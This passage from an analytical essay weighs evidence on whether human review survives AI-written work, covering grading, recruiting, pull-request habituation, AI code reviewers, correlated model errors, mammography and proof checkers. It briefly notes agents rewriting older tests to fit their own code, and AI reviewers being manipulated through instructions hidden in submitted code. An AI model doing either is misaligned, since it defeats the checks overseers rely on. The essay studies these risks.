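In the harsh version, teachers seem to have left more of the error in place when they thought it came from AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22% (0.30 points) larger, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics. Without those adjustments, the gap was 14% (0.20 points) larger.

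However, most of the uncorrected error was not specific to AI. The original grade was 3 points too low, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it still ended up 1.39 points off on average. People seem to stay close to the first answer they see, whoever produced it. This limits what a team loses when AI replaces a human author, because colleagues were already influenced by each other's answers when they checked them.

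Teachers trusted the algorithm more when it was harsh. Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". The evidence for this is suggestive, because teachers rated the grader's competence after choosing their own grade. The article also reports that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI grade. The paper presents these differences more tentatively, since some of the estimates overlap.

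The experiment can't show whether teachers check less as they get used to AI, because each teacher made only one judgement. The survey also took only about seven minutes, and no real student's grade depended on it. Teachers might take more care with their own classes, or less care when they have 120 scripts to mark by Monday.

Experts sometimes trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

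### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Both problems appear in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which tested whether people make less effort when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics for an interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's real ability. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

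Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a nearly perfect one. He told them how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The figures below combine the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each AI.

| AI's own accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
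| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, which is good evidence that people adjust their effort to how reliable they think the AI is. The evidence is weaker for Dell'Acqua's other conclusion, that better AI can lead to worse decisions. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance. On a ten-point measure that also included the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline result.

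Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. The 85% AI would have made 15 wrong decisions in every 100 on its own, while recruiters working with it made about 26. These recruiters would have done better if they had followed every recommendation. Collins also points out that the two AIs were described differently, with words such as "very pleased" and "pleased", and that this wording may have had more effect than the accuracy figures. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic that the difference in time would.

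Time is a poor measure of how well someone checks, because a reviewer can work hard and still replace correct answers with wrong ones. The recruiters with the weaker AI spent 10 seconds longer on each application than those without AI, but were about as accurate as the AI alone.

The experiment provides little evidence of habituation. Dell'Acqua compared the first 16 scored applications with the last 16 and found almost no change in the AI's effect on accuracy. Time per application fell from about 33 seconds to 28 for recruiters with the 75% AI, and from about 20 to 18 for those with the 85% AI. The two groups differed in effort from the start, as one would expect if recruiters were responding to what he had told them about the AI. But the task took only about an hour, and habituation may take months.

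### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people on GitHub to see whether they checked less over time. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, and together they submitted 11,429 reviews in the first seven months of 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into ten equal parts, and combined the results for everyone.

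| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Not everyone followed this pattern. When Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews, 52% of reviewers had become more approving, 28% less approving, and 20% hadn't changed. The combined approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, a smaller increase than the one in the table because each half mixes early and late reviews.

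The data rule out some simple explanations. The typical pull request didn't get smaller over the seven months. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, because the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Approval of agents' changes rose with the number a person had already reviewed, while the calendar date made little difference. The date should have mattered more if the agents had simply improved that year.

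The time from opening a pull request to reviewing it also rose, from a median of 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests waited longer in a queue and that people spent less time inspecting them, though the study did not measure inspection time. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also cut their comments the most. The researchers see this as a sign of habituation, since someone whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely.

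More approvals and fewer comments in the same reviews are weak evidence that reviewers are checking less. If the code had improved, reviewers who read every line would also approve more changes and comment less, because they would find fewer problems.

There are other innocent explanations for the rise in approvals. The study counts reviews, and one pull request can receive several. A reviewer who used to comment twice before approving a change, and now comments once, goes from one approval in three reviews to one in two. The study also doesn't separate operators from other reviewers, and operators may learn to give agents clearer instructions. Approval would then rise with experience only for agents' code, which is the pattern the researchers found.

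The reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but those comments stayed about as specific. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 comments from the same group to test whether they became vaguer, as they might if reviewers were losing interest. The paper measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments mentioned specific code, and whether they included a request. None of the four measures declined with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Reviewers may have found fewer problems, or they may have skimmed most changes and commented properly on the rest.

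The researchers did find a change when they used a language model to represent each comment's meaning as a list of numbers. People's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but they didn't all change in the same way. The researchers interpret this as a change in personal style. It could also be a change of subject, since someone who reviews login code in February and payment code in June will write about different things.

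Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how often people mentioned specific code, so the mentions would usually change too late to give an early warning. A model that used the numerical representations to recognise later comments scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, but always guessing "later" scored 0.71. Companies therefore can't yet rely on the wording of comments to detect when a reviewer has stopped paying attention.

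Even if these reviewers did look less closely, people in public projects later reviewed a larger share of agents' changes.

### When checking less makes sense

The best objection to this half of premise 4 is that people should check less when AI gets better. Let p be the chance that a piece of work contains an error, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays if

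p × d × L > c

Suppose 1% of changes contain a serious error, the reviewer catches 60% of these errors, each one would cost $5,000, and each check takes $20 of the reviewer's time. A check then prevents $30 in losses on average, which is more than it costs. If the AI improves until only 0.5% of changes contain a serious error, a check prevents only $15 in losses, and a reviewer who stops checking saves their employer money. If an error would cost $1 million, checking would still be worth the cost with one error in 10,000 changes.

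The study of 400 reviewers can't exclude this explanation because it didn't measure code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. If reviewers request changes only when they find a real fault, the share of reviews that request changes is roughly p × d. That share halved from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the table shows two ways this could have happened. The first two columns of numbers are invented to fit the observed shares.

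| Period | Changes with a fault | Faults caught | Reviews requesting changes | Changes with an escaped fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early reviews | 20% | 56% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| Late reviews, if the code improved | 10% | 56% | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| Late reviews, if people checked less well | 20% | 28% | 5.6% | 14.4% |

The review records would look the same in both cases, but escaped faults would halve in one and rise by almost two thirds in the other. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by planting similar faults early and late in a reviewer's experience, but none of these studies has done that with agents' code. There is good evidence that people monitor automation badly while doing other things and put in less effort when they believe their AI is good. It is still unproven that reviewers of agents' work miss a growing share of errors merely because they have reviewed so much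 of it.

The objection also depends on reviewers knowing when errors have become rare enough to stop checking. With the numbers above, checking is no longer worthwhile when p falls below about 0.67%, so the reviewer has to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, which is very hard to do from experience. A reviewer who checks 200 changes and catches 60% of the errors has a 30% chance of finding nothing if p is 1%, and a 55% chance if it is 0.5%. They would need to check about 750 changes without finding an error to be reasonably sure that p was below the threshold, but half of the 400 reviewers had submitted 17 reviews or fewer.

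Reviewers who check less also learn less about whether they are checking enough. They stop finding errors themselves and hear only about those that cause visible trouble, perhaps months later and in another department. They might not learn of the double refund until an accountant notices that the shop is short of money, and until then all their approvals seem correct.

People's impressions of an AI's error rate vary widely, even soon after they use it. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who had noticed errors in an AI's advice estimated its error rate at 24.4% on average if they had received information about its errors (standard deviation 17 percentage points) and 20.5% if they hadn't (standard deviation 14.6 points). People who accepted the AI's biased advice more readily also tended to find it more helpful.

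Even a reviewer who knows the average p accurately can misjudge when to check, because p depends on the task. Suppose nine in ten changes are simple and have a 0.1% chance of a serious error, while the rest are difficult and have a 5% chance. The average is 0.59%, which makes a check worth $17.70, so a reviewer who knows only the average will stop checking, even though checking a difficult change is worth $150. Operators also tend to give better models harder work, so a model's record on simple changes may be a poor guide to its next one.

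Even a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate exactly can make a sensible decision that lets more errors through. At an error rate of 1%, 1,000 changes contain 10 errors, and a reviewer who catches 60% of them misses 4. At 0.5%, they contain 5 errors, and if the reviewer sensibly stops checking, all 5 reach customers. The company saves $20,000 in checking costs, but one more error reaches customers than before. To get fewer than 4 errors without any checking, the AI's error rate would have to fall below 0.4%, or below about 0.13% if output also tripled.

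Dell'Acqua's paper includes a model of this effect. The AI gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1, and its precision is a, where a = 1 means that the score carries no information. If half of all applicants are good, the chance that an applicant with score s is good is

s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can accept what the score suggests or make an effort that always reveals the right answer. If C is the burden of that effort as a share of the value of a correct decision, the recruiter makes the effort only when the AI leaves enough doubt, with the chance that its suggestion is right between C and 1 − C.

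With C at 0.1, a recruiter whose AI is right 75% of the time accepts 20% of its answers unchecked, and 1.0% of the final decisions are wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the recruiter accepts 51% unchecked and 1.6% are wrong. At 97%, the recruiter accepts 90% unchecked, but only 0.7% are wrong because the AI makes so few mistakes. As the AI becomes more accurate, final decisions get worse before they get better, even though this recruiter never gets bored or distracted.

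The model exaggerates what effort can achieve, since recruiters without AI in Dell'Acqua's own experiment were right only 72% of the time. It also assumes that the recruiter cares about a wrong decision as much as the employer does. A reviewer usually puts in all the time that checking takes but bears only part of the loss from a missed error. If the programmer at the online shop feels only a tenth of the $5,000 loss, a check worth $30 to the shop is worth $3 to them, and they will stop checking long before the shop wants them to.

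## Whether AI reviewers, tests and proofs can replace a colleague

Premise 5 is that machines do not supply the missing checks. It is the premise most likely to become outdated, because AI reviewers (AI systems that examine work by people or other AIs) improve every few months. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that the premise is already false for most software.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

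Monperrus, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that agents can serve the purposes of code review more cheaply than colleagues can. He lists these purposes as finding defects, keeping code consistent, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, while a person usually reads only the changed lines. It can fix the problem it finds and rerun the tests, and it works the same way at any hour. It can also explain every change in writing, which he considers a more reliable way to spread knowledge than a busy colleague's remarks.

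He thinks the arrangement most firms have chosen, where agents write code and people must approve it, cannot last. A model's code looks plausible and consistent even when it is wrong, and people approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. As the agents produce more code, the review queue grows and people have less time for each change. The firm pays reviewers' salaries and accepts delays but gets only the appearance of assurance. He would have an independent agent review the code instead. People would step in when that agent is unsure, when a change is risky or alters the architecture, or when the law requires a named person to answer for it.

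Much of his case against human review fits the evidence on silent approvals and on the weak link between review and later defects. If colleagues catch little, an AI reviewer doesn't have to be very good to match them. But he has less evidence that AI reviewers are good. He reports no new experiment, and his most impressive figures come from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real faults in Python projects. The agents are given a description of each fault, whereas a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody has mentioned.

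Monperrus also answers several objections. An AI reviewer may silently approve something it doesn't understand, so he suggests requiring several agents, perhaps based on different models, to agree. That works only if the agents miss different things. He admits that someone could manipulate an AI reviewer by hiding instructions in submitted code, and that nobody has a complete defence against this. Teams could also lose informal conversations, he admits, and he recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for them.

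### A product built without hand-written code

OpenAI has tried something close to this. Lopopolo (2026) describes in *Harness engineering* how three OpenAI engineers started with an empty project in late August 2025 and let Codex write everything. Five months later they had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long.

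Most of the checking was automatic. An agent reviewed its own change, asked other agents to review it, and revised it until they all approved it. People could review a change but didn't have to, and over time agents took over almost all of the reviewing. Fixed rules controlled which parts of the program could depend on which others. Agents could also start a separate copy of the app for each change, click through it, read its logs, and record videos of a bug before and after the fix.

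Few of these checks could stop a merge. When a test failed only some of the time, the team often reran it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible in a project with little output, but that here "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Corrections were easy partly because most users were OpenAI employees, who could report faults to the team, so the same policy would be harder to defend for a program that pays pensions.

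Lopopolo writes that the product breaks and gets fixed, but he gives no count of bugs, failures or reverted changes. He also doesn't say how many of the 1,500 pull requests a person read, and there was no comparison team. The experiment therefore shows that a few people can build a working product this way, but not how many errors reached its users.

It does show some problems the agents did not solve by themselves. The agents copied poor patterns already in the code, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they wrote down their principles and had agents enforce them. People also kept testing the product, and their capacity for testing became the bottleneck.

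Agents also couldn't use anything the engineers had settled in a chat or simply knew, so the team wrote more and more of this knowledge into the project's files. Other companies could do the same, which would probably improve their AI reviewers. But someone has to realise that a fact is worth writing down, and a colleague often helps by mentioning one that nobody else had thought relevant.

### Merge rates and accepted comments

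Most studies of AI reviewers in ordinary use track what happened to a change or a comment afterwards. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests from a collection of agents' work on GitHub. Among those that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 on which only AI reviewers had commented and 68.4% of the 1,176 on which only people had. They conclude that AI reviewers should not replace human ones.

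A merge rate is a poor measure of how well a reviewer finds errors, because it falls when the reviewer spots a fatal flaw and rises when the reviewer approves everything. People may also comment mostly on changes they want, in which case many pull requests with only AI comments were ones that no maintainer cared about. Chowdhury and colleagues also looked at the 98 of these pull requests that developers had closed without merging. In 60% of them, no more than 30% of the AI comments raised an important problem. This could mean that useless comments drove contributors away, or that the code had few important problems.

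Acceptance rates for comments are also hard to interpret. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit made in 239 public projects. Developers replied to only 31,073 of them. They rejected 56.3% of those, accepted 36.4% and discussed the rest among themselves. Someone who agrees with a comment may fix the code without replying, and someone who finds it worthless may ignore it, so the rejection rate for all comments could be higher or lower.

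About 42% of the rejected comments were valid, but the developer had deliberately chosen a simpler design or preferred another style. False alarms made up 43% of rejections, or about 24% of all comments with replies. Acceptance had been rising by about half a percentage point a month when the data ended in September 2025.

Even a perfect acceptance rate would not show how many errors an AI reviewer missed, since it could make one correct comment and overlook nine bugs.

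*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, from before the projects used AI reviewers until after they had adopted agents. In projects that adopted review agents quickly, the time to a decision fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days per thousand lines of code. Review quality did not improve, though the study measured quality by warning signs in the process, such as very large changes, rather than by defects. AI involvement mainly increased one of these signs, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. A project that has one AI tool comment on everything will show this sign whether or not the tool finds bugs.

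When an agent began the review or several agents took part, agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases, and a person then added a single short comment. One person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. If that is typical, the person adds little to these reviews, and their value depends mostly on how much the agent finds.

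### Tests with known bugs

To measure that, researchers need changes with known bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 174 pull requests from Python projects, each of which had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. The best AI reviewers found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, found only 8.1%, although AI models judged 78% of its comments useful. A team that looked only at whether the comments were useful would have thought it a good reviewer. The earlier *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI reviewers identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

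Newer models get much better results. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built 1,000 review tasks from 98 public projects. Half contained a bug that a human reviewer had caught before the change was merged, and the other half contained a bug that people discovered only afterwards. Each model received the change and the rest of the code but was not told that there was a bug. The table gives the share of bugs that each model identified in its top five comments.

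| Model | Bugs caught by human reviewers | Bugs discovered after merging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

GPT-5 mini also found about a third of the bugs in Pereira and colleagues' test, where people had likewise discovered every bug after merging. So the higher scores at the bottom of the table probably come from better models rather than easier bugs. In the five months from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the average of the two columns rose from 47.7% to 71.9%. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

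These figures are strong evidence against premise 5. In a set of 100 of these bugs, 50 of each kind, the human reviewers missed 50, Opus 5 alone would have missed about 28, and together they would have missed about 18. Replacing the colleague with the AI would have cut missed bugs by almost half. But a team that already had both and dropped the colleague would have let through about 1.6 times as many bugs as before.

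The researchers chose to include equal numbers of the two kinds of bug, although they found roughly equal numbers of each when collecting them. The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed, so the true share of errors caught is lower for people and could be lower for AI.

Opus 5 found a smaller share of the bugs that human reviewers had missed than of those they had caught, which suggests that some bugs are hard for both to find. Still, 64% is about twice the share that a second person seems to catch in the spreadsheet experiments. The comparison is rough because the tasks are very different and some of the merged changes may not have had careful human review.

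The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two very large private codebases at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. To find the others, a reviewer had to know the project, read other files or run the program. The smaller share of visible bugs accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have learned about some of the public bugs in training, which would inflate the scores in the table.

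Yang and colleagues found cases where an AI reviewer relied on a misleading description of a code change. Human reviewers were better than AI at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and worse at catching severe bugs.

The test didn't count false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per change. If it comments as often on clean code, 100 changes would produce about 600 comments. A person or another agent has to decide which of them matter.

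Both benchmarks draw on projects' past pull requests, many of them from before agents existed. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested AI review of agents' work. Agents completed 113 programming tasks in three set-ups, and a model listed 882 problems by comparing their code with a reference solution. An AI reviewer found 23% of these problems when it saw only the code, and 30% when it also had a structured summary of the agent's instructions, messages and failed attempts. Among problems that explained why the code had failed the task's tests, the share found rose from 23% to 40% with the summary.

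The 23% can't be compared directly with Yang and colleagues' results, though it looks low next to them. Some of the 882 problems may only be differences from one valid solution. The reviewer that saw only the code wasn't given the agent's task, so some of the improvement may come from reading the request. An organisation can easily give its AI reviewers the original request as well as the code.

### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

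Giving an AI reviewer the original request helps only if it interprets the request better than the model that wrote the code. Suppose the operator of an online shop asks for a program that refunds customers who cancel "within a day". The shop's terms allow refunds until midnight on the following day, but the model writes the program and its tests with a 24-hour limit. The reviewing model interprets the phrase the same way and approves the program. The program then wrongly refuses some refunds, and neither the tests nor the review caught the error because both relied on the same misinterpretation.

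The AI product that reviews code is often the one that wrote it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with an AI review. In 84% of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. People may also have reviewed some of these pull requests, and one product can use several models, so the model that reviewed the code may not be the one that wrote it.

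Different models make many of the same mistakes, which limits the value of using another company's model as a reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models improve. Models that judged other models' answers gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

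Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key marks a wrong answer as correct, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. A wrong option can also tempt both models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people, but only on forecasts. The errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

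Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much such a correlation matters. Let p₁ be the share of false claims that one model accepts, p₂ the share that another accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the second model shares a fraction p + ρ(1 − p) of the first one's errors. The term p is the fraction expected by chance, and ρ(1 − p) is the addition from shared weaknesses. The table applies this formula to 1,000 false claims. It uses the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, which were 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family.

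| Correlation between errors | Both wrong, if each accepts 10% | Both wrong, if each accepts 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.26 | 33 | 2.7 |
| 0.36 | 42 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |

If the errors were independent, cutting both models' error rates tenfold would cut their shared errors a hundredfold. With a correlation of 0.26, shared errors fall only about twelvefold. As models become very accurate, they share almost no errors by chance, but the second model still misses a fraction of the first one's errors roughly equal to the correlation ρ, however good it is. If correlation also rises with accuracy, as Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, the benefit of a second model shrinks further.

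Choosing a second model from another family made little difference in Gorbett and colleagues' own data. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. The individual models' error rates mattered more. The 15 open-weight models in the study are weaker than the best commercial ones, and they judged fixed claims instead of each other's work.

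These results weaken Monperrus's proposal to ask several agents and require agreement. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Disagreement between models, which a majority vote discards, could therefore be a useful signal that a person should check the answer.

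There is less evidence from code review itself. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the only reviewer in their test, and it found 16–17% of the listed problems in its own code and 24–28% in code by two other models. Shared blind spots could explain this difference, but GPT-5.6 Sol's code also had only about half as many listed problems, and the ones that remained may have been harder to find.

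Yang and colleagues found that using several AI agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. In the same data, Opus 5 caught 72% of the bugs, and adding the human reviewers' findings raised that to 82%.

No model can catch an error if it lacks the necessary fact. For example, an operator might ask for accounts to close after 30 days when the contracts allow 60. A model that can search the contracts might detect the conflict, and companies are giving agents access to more of their documents.

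### Tests as a record of what colleagues knew

Automated tests avoid some weaknesses of both human and AI reviewers. They run in full on every change, and their results don't depend on a reviewer's alertness or on anyone's claim that the code works. But if an agent misreads a request, the tests it writes for its own code can contain the same mistake.

Older tests can be more independent. Suppose a colleague in billing wrote a test in which a customer with a 60-day contract is 45 days late and keeps the account. When an agent writes the 30-day rule years later, that test fails, revealing the problem the colleague would have pointed out, even if they have left. This protection is lost if the agent changes the old test to match its new code and nobody reviews the change. That is a real risk, since some public projects merged most of their agents' changes to tests without human review.

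Luo and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much tests miss. Of the 880 listed problems they could classify, only 51 caused code to fail its task's official tests. Many of the rest may have been minor, but the tests would have flagged few of them.

Premise 5 is therefore false for a large and growing share of ordinary bugs. On bugs recognisable from the code, the best AI reviewers of mid-2026 already did better than the human reviewers whose work they repeated, and stronger models have appeared since. The premise still holds for mistakes in the request itself and mistakes that depend on facts nobody has written down. An operator is also least likely to catch these mistakes alone, because the operator made the request.

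### Removing the second reader of mammograms

Unlike these studies, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening removed a human check at random and counted the errors that escaped. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In this trial, called MASAI, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to either this standard reading or reading with AI support.

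In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A radiologist therefore still read every mammogram, and the AI replaced the second reader in most cases. The results appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 and *The Lancet* in 2026. The table's fourth row is derived from the two rows above it.

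| Result | Two radiologists | With AI support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 93 | 82 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

With AI support, screening found 29% more cancers while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about as common with AI support (1.5% of women) as without it (1.4%). Some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly ever to do harm, so finding more of them doesn't by itself prove a benefit.

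Cancers found between screenings are the better measure, because they include those that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers aimed to show only that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and the plausible range ended at 18% worse. This is much better evidence for replacing a human check than anything in software. But it comes from one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and a single reader might rely more on the program after several years.

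Mammography suits this kind of replacement because the program answers the same question about every image, so it can't misread the request. Developers can train and test it on many old images for which they know whether the woman had cancer. Biopsies and later diagnoses also reveal errors, and hospitals can count them. In software, each change has a different purpose, and people may not discover an error for years, if ever.

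The AI also played no part in making the image, and a tumour has no connection to the program that looks for it. A model that reviews another model's code, however, may share the tendencies that produced the error. The trial therefore supports using AI as a second reader of something it did not make, alongside a trained person who looks every time, but not using AI to both produce the work and check it.

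### What a proof leaves to check

Mathematics has a check that doesn't depend on whether the writer and the checker think alike. In a language such as Lean, the author writes a proof in enough detail for a small, fixed program to verify every step by the rules of logic, regardless of how convincing the argument sounds. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, whether a professor or an AI wrote it.

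In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. This is a clear case of one person directing more output than they could read, but it did little harm because a proof-checking program covered what the researcher did not check.

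Human review mattered for the original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles announced the proof in 1993, and questions from a referee, Nick Katz, led him to a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it. A proof checker would have rejected that step even if no referee had asked the right question.

The checker can't verify that the author has proved the right statement. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the author forgets the word "positive", the statement is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the checker will never accept a proof. Proving too little is more dangerous, because the checker will accept the proof. For example, the author might accidentally limit n to multiples of 4, which gives a true statement that is much easier to prove.

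A reader can guard against this by checking the statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind it, which can be far shorter than the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means checking little more than a line about whole numbers. Newer mathematics may rest on pages of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can make a valid proof irrelevant.

Programmers can also prove things about software, but the same limit applies. Suppose someone proves that a shop's program never issues a refund larger than the price of the order. The program could still refund a customer twice, because each refund would be within that limit. The proof would need to cover the total refunded for each order, and someone has to think of that. Likewise, someone could prove that a program closes exactly those accounts that have been unpaid for 30 days, but the program would still be wrong if customers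 were promised 60 days.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs, found through code review and testing, in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. The bugs came from assumptions that the proofs relied on, mostly at the interface between the verified code and other software.

A proof can spare a colleague almost all of the reading, but the colleague still has to check that the specification describes what the program should do. Checking the statement of a theorem may take a minute, but the specification for a payments system can run to many pages, and the operator who approved it may be the only person who has read it.

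## Rules and practices that restore an independent check

Machines are weakest at catching mistakes in the request, so some operators will still need a second person to review the work. A few laws and professional standards require one. In other cases, operators have to arrange the review themselves and give up some of the speed that made working alone attractive.

### Rules that require a second person

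Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires two people to check decisions involving remote biometric identification. In this process, an AI system identifies people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The European Commission's *Recital 17* excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner.

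If other laws allow a stadium to use cameras that match visitors with a list of banned fans, the stadium can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Both people start from the AI's proposed match, and the Article doesn't require anyone to hide the first person's answer from the second. The process still sounds more independent than the nurses' double-checks, where the first nurse usually told the second what to expect.

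The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies have some of the strongest reasons to use these systems, so the exception could exempt many of the most serious cases.

The rule isn't in force yet. A 2026 amendment postponed its start to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

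Someone running such a system alone would need at least one other qualified person. For other high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, Article 14 requires effective human oversight but doesn't set a number of people, so one trained overseer may be enough.

Finance has long had a rule called separation of duties, under which no one person controls every step of a transaction. One clerk adds a supplier to the system, another approves payments, and a third compares those payments with the bank statement. The third clerk can catch an error without rereading anyone's work because the first two can't change the bank statement.

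A sole trader can't separate duties in this way. Under the COSO framework, which many American companies use to design their financial controls, managers should choose alternative controls where separation isn't practical. For example, a sole trader could pay an outside accountant to compare the books with the bank statement each month.

American standards for auditing listed companies are stricter. Before an accounting firm releases an audit report, a qualified reviewer from outside the audit team must approve it. The firm can hire that reviewer from outside the firm, so a firm with only one partner can still comply.

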